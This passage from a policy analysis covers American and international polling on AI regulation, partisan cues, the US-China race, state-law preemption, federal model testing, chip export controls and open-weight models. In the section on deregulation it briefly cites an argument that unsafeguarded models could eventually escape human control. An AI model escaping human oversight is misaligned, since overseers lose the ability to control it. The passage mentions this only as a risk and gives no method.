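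This switch resembles views of the budget deficit, which worried Democrats more under Bush and Republicans more under Obama. People may simply trust a government run by their own party, but they may also be responding to AI policy, which changed in January 2025 when Trump repealed Biden's executive order. A Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to doubt that an administration opposed to such rules will write them. The switch therefore shows that people's answers depend on who is president, but it doesn't show whether they were judging his policy or his party.

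There is even less survey evidence about particular developers. Nobody seems to have published a poll, broken down by party, on whether voters trust Anthropic more than OpenAI or on which side they took in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Polls from around that time are only loosely related. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released four days after a judge first suspended the measures against Anthropic, found concern about the military's use of AI. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that voters are deeply sceptical of multibillion-dollar government AI contracts. Someone with that view might have sided with Anthropic because it resisted the Pentagon, or disliked it for having taken the Pentagon's money.

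This gap in the polling matters because the dispute was close to a natural experiment on political influence. Trump denounced Anthropic on 27 February 2026 without any new evidence that Claude had become more dangerous. If a pollster had asked about Anthropic and OpenAI before and after that day, and Republicans' trust had fallen in Anthropic but not in OpenAI, that would have been strong evidence that they took their view from the president.

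### What people would give up for safety

Pollsters have asked much more about trade-offs, and the results depend heavily on how clearly they state the downside of caution. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, used the simplest kind of question, with no mention of a rival. In that poll, 76 percent prioritised safety and 12 percent innovation. Among Republicans, the split was 73 to 18 percent.

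*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that, when asked by Fox News, eight in ten voters favoured "a careful approach" to AI to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". The careful option included a benefit but no stated drawback, so voters could choose it while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

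The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 whether they wanted stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China", according to the summary of the question in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). A majority still did. Swartz, the firm's head of product, gives no exact shares, but "majority" suggests a less lopsided result than Fox's.

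Slowing AI development is a more drastic step than adopting rules. Americans were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to a Politico poll published on 16 September and quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the same poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

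| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Safety or innovation | 76 to 12 percent for safety |
| Balara (Fox News) | A careful approach, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 percent for care |
| Swartz (Change Research) | Stricter rules that might give China the lead, or no stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard (Politico) | Whether a slowdown that might put the US behind is acceptable | Split |

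Support for caution is lower in polls that state the possible loss more explicitly, but the polls also differ in date, sample and method. Politico's question came out just as Trump and Amodei were arguing about this trade-off.

Wording can have this effect without changing anyone's values. Let s be how much a voter cares about safety rules, l how much the same voter cares about the American lead, and p the chance that the rules would lose the lead. The voter should prefer the rules when

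s > p × l.

A voter with s = 5 and l = 8 cares more about leading than about safety, but still chooses the rules as long as p is below 5/8, or about 63 percent. Fox's question doesn't specify p, so voters have to guess it. If the question said China would certainly take the lead, p would be 1 and the same voter would oppose the rules. Advocates on either side can therefore get the survey result they want by changing how likely the question makes that loss sound.

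Voters appear to want both an American lead in AI and stricter rules at home. In March 2025 Change Research found that most supported keeping the lead and slowing China's AI development, and that most also preferred stricter domestic rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in both parties chose the stricter rules. Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on the 2026 question, which named China. Some Republicans may have changed their minds between the two surveys, or the mention of China may have reduced their support for regulation.

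A poll's sponsor also matters, since whoever pays usually helps choose the questions. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The survey found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology, but respondents gave separate opinions on these goals and were not asked to choose between them. The one-page release of *Trump and AI* names no sponsor, which is a reason to give it less weight.

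Still, pollsters without an obvious stake have found similar results. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 percent of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view held by majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

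People agree that somebody should regulate AI, but not on who should do it. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent chose Congress and 11 percent chose the president.

### Republican opinion before and after the "hoax" post

Trump called warnings about AI a hoax on 14 September 2026. If his supporters came to share that view, fewer Republicans should have been worried about AI at the end of the month than before he spoke. The best evidence would be two polls, one from before that date and one from after, in which the same pollster asked the same question about the pace or dangers of AI and reported the results by party. Nobody seems to have published such a pair.

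Even a proper pair of polls could miss a fair-sized change. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Between 24 and 28 September, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly. The full results from AP-NORC (2026) give a margin of error of 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans. To compare two independent samples of that precision, one combines their margins:

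√(4.7² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.6 points.

A smaller change could easily be due to sampling. AP-NORC's actual July poll was less precise, with 379 Republicans and a margin of 6.0 points (AP-NORC 2026), so a change since then would have to exceed about 7.6 points (√(6.0² + 4.7²)). Neither comparison would reliably detect a change of mind among one in twenty Republicans, or millions of people, if Trump had caused one.

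The closest baseline comes from a different pollster, YouGov, which asked about the pace of AI in three polls. *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reports the poll from early May, YouGov (2026) reports one from around the start of June, and YouGov reports another from July. YouGov describes the early May question only as similar to the next one. The table shows the percentage in each party who said AI was moving too fast.

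| 2026 poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 68 | 77 | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 66 | 71 | 5 |
| YouGov, July | 56 | 68 | 12 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September | 54 | 76 | 22 |

Republicans appear to have become less worried by July, well before Trump's post, and their level of worry hardly changed afterwards. The 10-point fall between the start of June and July is probably real. If each YouGov sample of Republicans had a margin of error of about 6 points, a change would need to exceed 8.5 points to be statistically significant. Party messages could still have caused the fall, since industry groups and Republican politicians began to blame China for opposition to data centres in June. But the government also restricted two Anthropic models that month, which may have reassured some Republicans that someone was overseeing AI.

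The apparent stability between July and September is less certain, because the two pollsters' results aren't directly comparable. About 11 percent of YouGov's respondents in July chose none of the three answers (too fast, too slow or about right), compared with about 3 percent of AP-NORC's. If one excludes these people and assumes they were equally common in both parties, the share who said "too fast" fell from about 63 to 56 percent among Republicans and rose from about 76 to 78 percent among Democrats. That would mean Republicans moved in Trump's direction, though a 7-point change is still just within the combined margin of error. The pollsters may also differ in how they classify independents who lean towards a party.

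More than half of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast two weeks after President Trump had dismissed such worries, so a collapse in Republican concern is very unlikely. These figures can't show whether he shifted Republican opinion by a few points.

Many Republicans may not have heard Trump's message. *Trump and AI* surveyed voters on 15 and 16 September, immediately after the post. Among Republicans, 40 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were not sure. But every Republican in the sample had an opinion on his performance as president, and 77 percent approved. Zaller's model predicts that opinion will change little when so few people have received the message. The Republicans who had noticed Trump's position did not necessarily share it. Republicans thought, by 42 to 28 percent, that he cared more about innovation than safety,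 although most of them preferred safety themselves.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Without an earlier result for the same question, we cannot tell how much of that 24-point gap was new.

Questions about how well Trump handles AI don't help much, because people may answer them mainly based on their opinion of Trump. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31 percent approved of how he was dealing with AI, the same share that approved of his presidency as a whole. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57 percent thought he had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March. The pollsters published that result on the day of the "hoax" post, so his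 ratings on AI were already falling before the post.

The same poll provides better evidence that Trump's influence is limited. He has promoted data centres since January 2025, yet Republicans opposed having one in their own community by 52 to 18 percent. Even among his strongest supporters, 42 percent were opposed and 25 percent in favour. They were still the most receptive group, so his backing may have helped somewhat, but it did not outweigh their concerns about the local effects.

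### Whether partisan champions hurt a popular cause

Supporters of AI regulation have to decide how much their choice of spokesperson matters. An optimist would argue that voters of both parties already want stricter rules, so having a well-known left-winger such as Senator Bernie Sanders as its champion would do the cause little harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. A politician who took up the issue could turn this vague approval into votes and legislation.

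The September polls give the optimist some support, because concern among Republicans persisted despite their own president's open hostility to the cause. But the polls don't show what would happen if the cause became identified with Democrats, which might put off Republicans who had felt free to ignore Trump.

Broad approval of AI regulation also doesn't reliably predict how people will judge a particular bill, because nearly everyone can support "guardrails" while imagining rules they like. Students in Cohen's research judged two very different welfare programmes almost entirely by which party backed them. A Republican voter who wants AI safety might similarly reject a law once it became associated with Democrats. Few of the polls on regulation described a specific law or identified its supporters, so their results can't rule out this effect.

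Neither party is yet clearly more trusted on AI, though the answer choices in some polls obscure this. In April, Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reported that 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent Republicans, so nearly everyone chose a party. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted more on AI, only 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent said they trusted neither. In July, 51 percent had told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

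Partisan advocacy could be safer when so many people have no party preference, because there is no settled division to worsen. But if Guisinger and Saunders are right that people listen only to their own side once the parties have divided, a partisan campaign now could eliminate the chance to persuade both parties' voters later.

A champion could also make a law harder to pass even if the cause stays popular. In AP-NORC's September figures, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI is moving too fast. Suppose a Democratic campaign raised the first figure to 80 and lowered the second to 44. If the parties were of equal size, 62 percent of their members combined would still agree, only 3 points fewer than before. But most Republicans would no longer agree, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which usually means votes from both parties.

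The claim that partisan champions do no harm is therefore plausible for national opinion but unproven for legislation. A Republican champion such as Mike Rogers might be less risky, because Republican voters would find it harder to dismiss the cause as Democratic.

### Capability and trust in other countries

Many people outside the United States also think that China is ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. In 11 of the countries, including the American allies Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority believed that China led the United States in AI capability and innovation.

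Respondents to a Public First survey trusted their own country's AI models most. Japan's models ranked next overall, just ahead of those from the United States, while China's drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Few people outside Japan use Japanese models, so most respondents had no experience with them and were probably judging Japan itself. This suggests that a country's general reputation affects trust in its AI. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, Americans trusted a chatbot less when it was labeled Chinese, even though it was otherwise identical.

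The preference for domestic models is harder to interpret because social identity theory predicts it, but people also have practical reasons for it. A person can complain to a domestic regulator or sue a domestic company, and more than three-quarters of respondents wanted their data to stay in their own country.

Of these surveys, Public First's question comes closest to comparing fear of American AI with fear of Chinese AI. Among people outside the United States, 19 percent said they didn't trust an American model, but most of that group used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Americans treat Chinese technology similarly. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app on Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok. Distrust of a country's technology may mean less than it seems if it doesn't stop people from using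 it. Distrust is also not quite the same as fear, since a person can distrust a chatbot because it makes things up.

### Safety and ideology in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* offers the broadest evidence on whether political views determine what people want from regulation. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals with randomly varied features. One proposal might put safety first and leave oversight to companies under national rules, while another might promote innovation under an international body. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

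Safety mattered most when people chose between proposals. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, winning about 56 percent of the time versus 44. That effect was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. The pattern held for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The 56-to-44 split is much closer than the 76-to-12 split in *Trump and AI*, partly because each proposal also had other features for people to weigh.

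Left–right ideology predicted neither general support for regulating AI nor the choice between safety and innovation. Trust in government didn't predict general support for regulation either. People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally leaned more towards safety. This suggests that people's ideas about the technology matter more than their politics.

Ideology could still matter indirectly. To explain general support for regulation, the researchers compared people of different ideologies who saw AI as equally risky. This comparison leaves out any influence politics has by changing how risky people think AI is. Some of the influence may well be of this kind, since Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call AI's risks very serious in YouGov's September poll. The result also pools seven countries where "left" and "right" mean different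 things, so the average could hide a real division in one of them. Ideology is also different from loyalty to a president.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. In the two leading AI powers, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The researchers suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. If so, the narrative of an AI race could weaken support for a treaty in the two countries that would most need to sign it, though the survey did not ask why people chose national rules.

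Surveys of ordinary citizens may also be poor evidence of what policymakers think. Officials seldom answer polls about whom they fear, and the study's nearest substitute was a group with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. Compared with other respondents, this group favoured safety less strongly and government control more strongly. If officials resemble this group, that could help explain why policy in Washington and Beijing gives innovation more weight than the public does.

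### How far to trust answers from China

Chinese, British and American respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI. But support for regulation has a different political meaning in each country. The Chinese government already regulates AI and proudly says so, so a Chinese respondent who supports regulation is endorsing official policy. An American who supported it in December 2025 was, if anything, criticising the Trump administration.

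The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The researchers think people in countries such as China and India may have more hope that technology will bring growth. Respondents worried about giving a politically awkward answer might also favour innovation because the state promotes it heavily. The same caution could help explain why Chinese respondents preferred government to company control.

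Chinese respondents preferred national rules for AI even though Beijing regularly calls for global governance, so they were not simply repeating the official line. People who only wanted to please the authorities would probably have chosen international rules, unless they thought national rules were the patriotic answer.

Researchers can reduce the pressure to give a safe answer with a list experiment. They show half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government uses AI to watch people too closely". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed which statements they chose. If only 15 percent admitted to it when asked directly, that suggests about 25 percent were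 hiding their view. The seven-country study asked about AI openly, which is probably safe enough for a question about innovation but would be much less so for one about whether the Communist Party's own use of AI is dangerous.

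## How views of the threat feed into policy on regulation, open models and chips

In January 2026 members of Congress cited the AI race with China to support very different policies. Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy and commerce committee, spoke of an arms race while his committee considered a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, wanted more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, wanted to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said the competition was real but that people used the story of a race "to unlock" policies that need to be judged on their own merits.

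These politicians saw China as the rival but disagreed about which American policies would weaken it. To choose a policy, they also had to judge how much safety rules slow a company down, how long a lead lasts, and whether China would suffer more from losing American chips or from depending on them.

### Regulation as a handicap

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. His AI Action Plan followed in July. As Mollenkamp quotes it, the plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and said that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Senator Ted Cruz had made the same argument that spring, saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

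The administration was most concerned about state laws. ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reports that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025 and quotes Trump's warning that, without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us". He wanted preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

Congress did not pass the preemption of state AI laws that Trump wanted. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate rejected a similar pause by 99 votes to 1 in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. In December Republican leaders left preemption out of the annual defence bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that prominent figures in Trump's movement opposed preemption, as did many state lawmakers and attorneys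 general. Most of the Republicans who opposed it presumably also wanted to beat China.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund and assigned two federal agencies to look for ways to override state rules.

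None of this cancels a state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to cancel one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Congress had not passed a preemption law by late November 2026. Colorado had nevertheless weakened its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

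The race argument supports uniform rules better than it supports weak ones. Fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, but a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lax one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, July 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argued that the bill would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

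The leading AI bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. That would please many safety advocates, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes floor preemption more likely.

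### The case that deregulation weakens security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that national security matters and argues that deregulation harms it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this view makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, safety rules slow companies substantially, and arriving first brings more security than hurried development takes away.

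Abiri supports the first point with figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Published research, open models and people changing jobs all spread knowledge quickly. He argues that if a lead disappears within months, the country has accepted lasting risks for a brief advantage.

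However, a country can keep its lead even if each of its models is ahead only briefly. Epoch AI's index shows American companies staying ahead in this way from 2023 to 2025. A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal in cybersecurity, if defenders use the time to repair software before attackers get an equally capable model.

Abiri's evidence on how regulation affects companies is mixed. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut its processing time for outside data by 58 percent. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision, and those that finished the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better companies to begin with. Abiri also notes that the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that reform can speed up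 a regulator, but it doesn't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law that raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri's Chinese example supports both sides of the debate over regulation. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Chinese companies therefore do face rules, contrary to what some American opponents of regulation suppose. But six months is also about the length of the American lead, so an American company would have good reason to fear such a delay. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard, so the design of a review may matter more than whether it exists.

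Abiri's third point applies however fast China catches up. Without safeguards, he argues, American models could help foreign propagandists and hackers now, help small groups make biological weapons later, and eventually escape human control. A country could win the race and still suffer any of these harms. A supporter of deregulation could reply that American restraint won't prevent them if a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. Who is right depends partly on whether China would slow down too.

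### When slowing down pays

To see how these judgements combine, suppose our country and a rival must each decide whether to slow down for safety or race ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for us.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 10 | 2 |
| We race | 7 | 4 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows, and assume for now that it is the same whatever we do. The average score from slowing is

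10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p,

and the average score from racing is

7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p.

If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing scores 2 + 8p and racing scores 4 + 3p, so slowing is better when p is above 0.4. If the rival would slow only in response to our slowing, racing always scores 4, and slowing is better when p is above 0.25.

Now suppose we become more afraid of accidents at our own companies and subtract 2 points from both racing outcomes. Racing then scores 2 + 3p, so slowing is better for any p above zero. We now favor a different policy, even though we trust the rival no more than before.

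Greater fear of the rival makes slowing down less attractive, but not always enough to change the decision. If slowing alone would leave us at the rival's mercy, and so scores −2 instead of 2, the average score from slowing in the original example becomes −2 + 12p. Slowing is then better only when p, the chance that the rival also slows, exceeds two-thirds. Someone who thinks the rival is dangerous but 70 percent likely to keep its side of a bargain should still slow down.

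The answer changes completely if racing alone brings a decisive prize. Give that outcome 12 points instead of 7 in the original table, and racing scores

12p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 8p,

which is always 2 points better than slowing. Trust doesn't help, because even if the rival is certain to slow, 12 is better than 10. If the rival has the same scores, both countries race and end up with 4 points each, although both would prefer 10.

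Only enforcement helps in this case. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a country that races while the other slows, and the penalty takes f points from it. Slowing is better when f × p exceeds 2, so at p = 0.8 the penalty must exceed 2.5 points. The Regulation Sacrifice makes most sense to people who believe a lead in AI would be decisive. People who doubt this, or who fear accidents at home, can regard China as a serious threat and still prefer to slow down.

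### Washington's turn towards testing

The Trump administration became more worried about American models in spring 2026. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve urgently called in the chief executives of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model.

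According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. The agreement resembled Biden's revoked order, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government.

Trump was due to sign an order on testing AI models on 21 May but called it off a few hours before. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, officials develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count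 as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

The review would rarely shorten the American lead by the full thirty days, because researchers can work on the next model while officials test the finished one. Losing all thirty days would use up between an eighth and a third of a lead of three to eight months. The review delays customers more, because they have to wait for the finished model. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn companies that rely on frontier models to expect delays. The tests also cover only part of the danger, since the order sets its threshold by cyber capability and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

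The June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models soon made the framework look less voluntary. Stratfor, a political risk analysis firm, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that a president with secret rules could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. The centre wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

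The administration has not eased that concern. It finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could learn what to look for from detailed cyber tests, but the rules for approving a model's release are much less sensitive.

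### Selling chips to China or denying them

American politicians who want to beat China disagree most directly about chips. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, and China can't yet make enough of them. One camp concludes that every chip sold to China helps a rival catch up. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, called it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage. His committee has approved a bill that would require some chips to verify their own location, so that officials can tell if smugglers have diverted them.

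The other camp, which includes David Sacks, would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which then earn less money to improve their products. Programmers also get used to Nvidia's software and find it hard to switch. Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on research, and Washington can still cut off supplies later.

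That last advantage is partly self-defeating, because a customer that knows its supplier may cut it off has every reason to develop an alternative. Beijing has known this since the first broad controls in October 2022, and it can buy American chips now while still subsidising Chinese ones. Denial has a similar weakness, because it gives Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor. The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about how long China needs to make competitive chips. If it needs ten years, selling to it gives away a long advantage, but if it needs two, refusing to sell gains little and costs American companies a large market.

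The effect of the controls so far is also disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that DeepSeek trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 on H800 chips, a weaker version Nvidia made for China, at a reported training cost of $6 million. Total development costs were probably much higher. The episode shows that clever engineering can make up for some missing hardware, but the same engineers would presumably have done better with more and faster chips.

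The dependence argument is more persuasive for countries other than China. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to help American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Someone could easily support selling chips to India or Brazil for this reason and oppose selling them to China.

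Until recently, Chinese developers could use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The data centre licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this remote access. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. If that is right, access to chips still limits Chinese developers considerably, despite what DeepSeek achieved in 2025.

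Voters lean towards denying China AI chips. American Compass, a conservative think tank, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. The questions gave arguments for selling AI chips to China, for banning sales, and for selling only chips a year or two behind the best.

| Group | Ban all sales | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
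| All | 58 | 33 | 9 |
| Democrats | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Independents | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Generation Z | 39 | 49 | 12 |

Republicans were the party group most in favor of restrictions, with 67 percent supporting a complete ban. American Compass itself supports a complete ban, but its survey questions presented each side's case fairly. The result for Generation Z is based on only 122 respondents and could easily be off by nine percentage points.

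Support for a ban on chip sales to China doesn't depend on thinking it important to win the AI race. Only 39 percent of Democrats thought winning was important, yet half of them wanted to ban all sales. When asked to choose the best argument for restrictions, 44 percent of people who supported a complete ban chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, and only 17 percent chose the need for the biggest possible lead. Supporters of a ban didn't necessarily want a wider break with China either. Of all respondents, 66 percent hoped Trump would make a deal with Xi to increase economic cooperation.

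### Open models and bans on DeepSeek

Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models, and Americans draw opposite conclusions from this. Supporters of openness worry that programmers around the world will build their products on free Chinese models. China would then set technical standards, and its censors could influence the models' answers about politics. These supporters therefore want American companies to release good open models of their own. The AI Action Plan adopted this argument and said that open models have "geostrategic value". According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, advocates of open-source AI celebrated the plan's calls for investment in open models, although the government has limited resources and influence in this area.

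Supporters of restrictions point out that China can download American open models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that the researchers had no permission and that the model was outdated, but Meta had no way to enforce the prohibition or take the weights back. Anthropic could switch off access to its models when the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but nobody could have done that with Kimi K3.

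The danger an American open model adds depends on what people can already download. If it is no better than the best Chinese open model, withholding it denies attackers very little. If it is as good as the best closed models, releasing it could give attackers and Chinese developers abilities they would otherwise wait months for. A government worried about China could therefore sensibly encourage open releases up to the level of the best Chinese open model and test anything stronger before release.

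In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government use, and Texas and several other American states banned it from government devices. Officials mostly worried about data, because the DeepSeek app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the authorities can demand access to them. That is a good reason to keep sensitive government information out of the app, but it doesn't apply to someone who downloads the model's weights and runs them on their own computers. Microsoft, for example, offered customers a DeepSeek model on its own servers, though its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that the company did not allow employees to use the DeepSeek app.

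Running a model locally doesn't remove the risk that it will give politically slanted answers, write insecure code or be easier for outsiders to hijack. Buyers can test for these faults, which can occur in a model from any country. Justifying a ban on the weights therefore requires evidence about the model itself, whereas the app's transfer of data to China is enough to justify banning the app. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which might have made it illegal to download the weights.

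Some governments applied the same standard to American products. India's finance ministry told its staff in early 2025 to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025 because it was unsatisfied with the company's answers about personal data, and it had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over similar concerns. These decisions were evidently not just about China. A government that bans only DeepSeek is judging the country as well as the product, though it may have a good reason, since Beijing can compel a Chinese company to hand over data.

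### Security, money and bargaining

A policy probably reflects a perceived threat if officials change it when the evidence of danger changes, apply it to everyone who poses the same danger, and keep it even when it hurts their other goals. If it mainly benefits companies that asked for it, or if officials trade it for something unrelated, commercial interest or bargaining explains it better. Most of Washington's AI policies have more than one cause, but some fit one explanation much better than the others.

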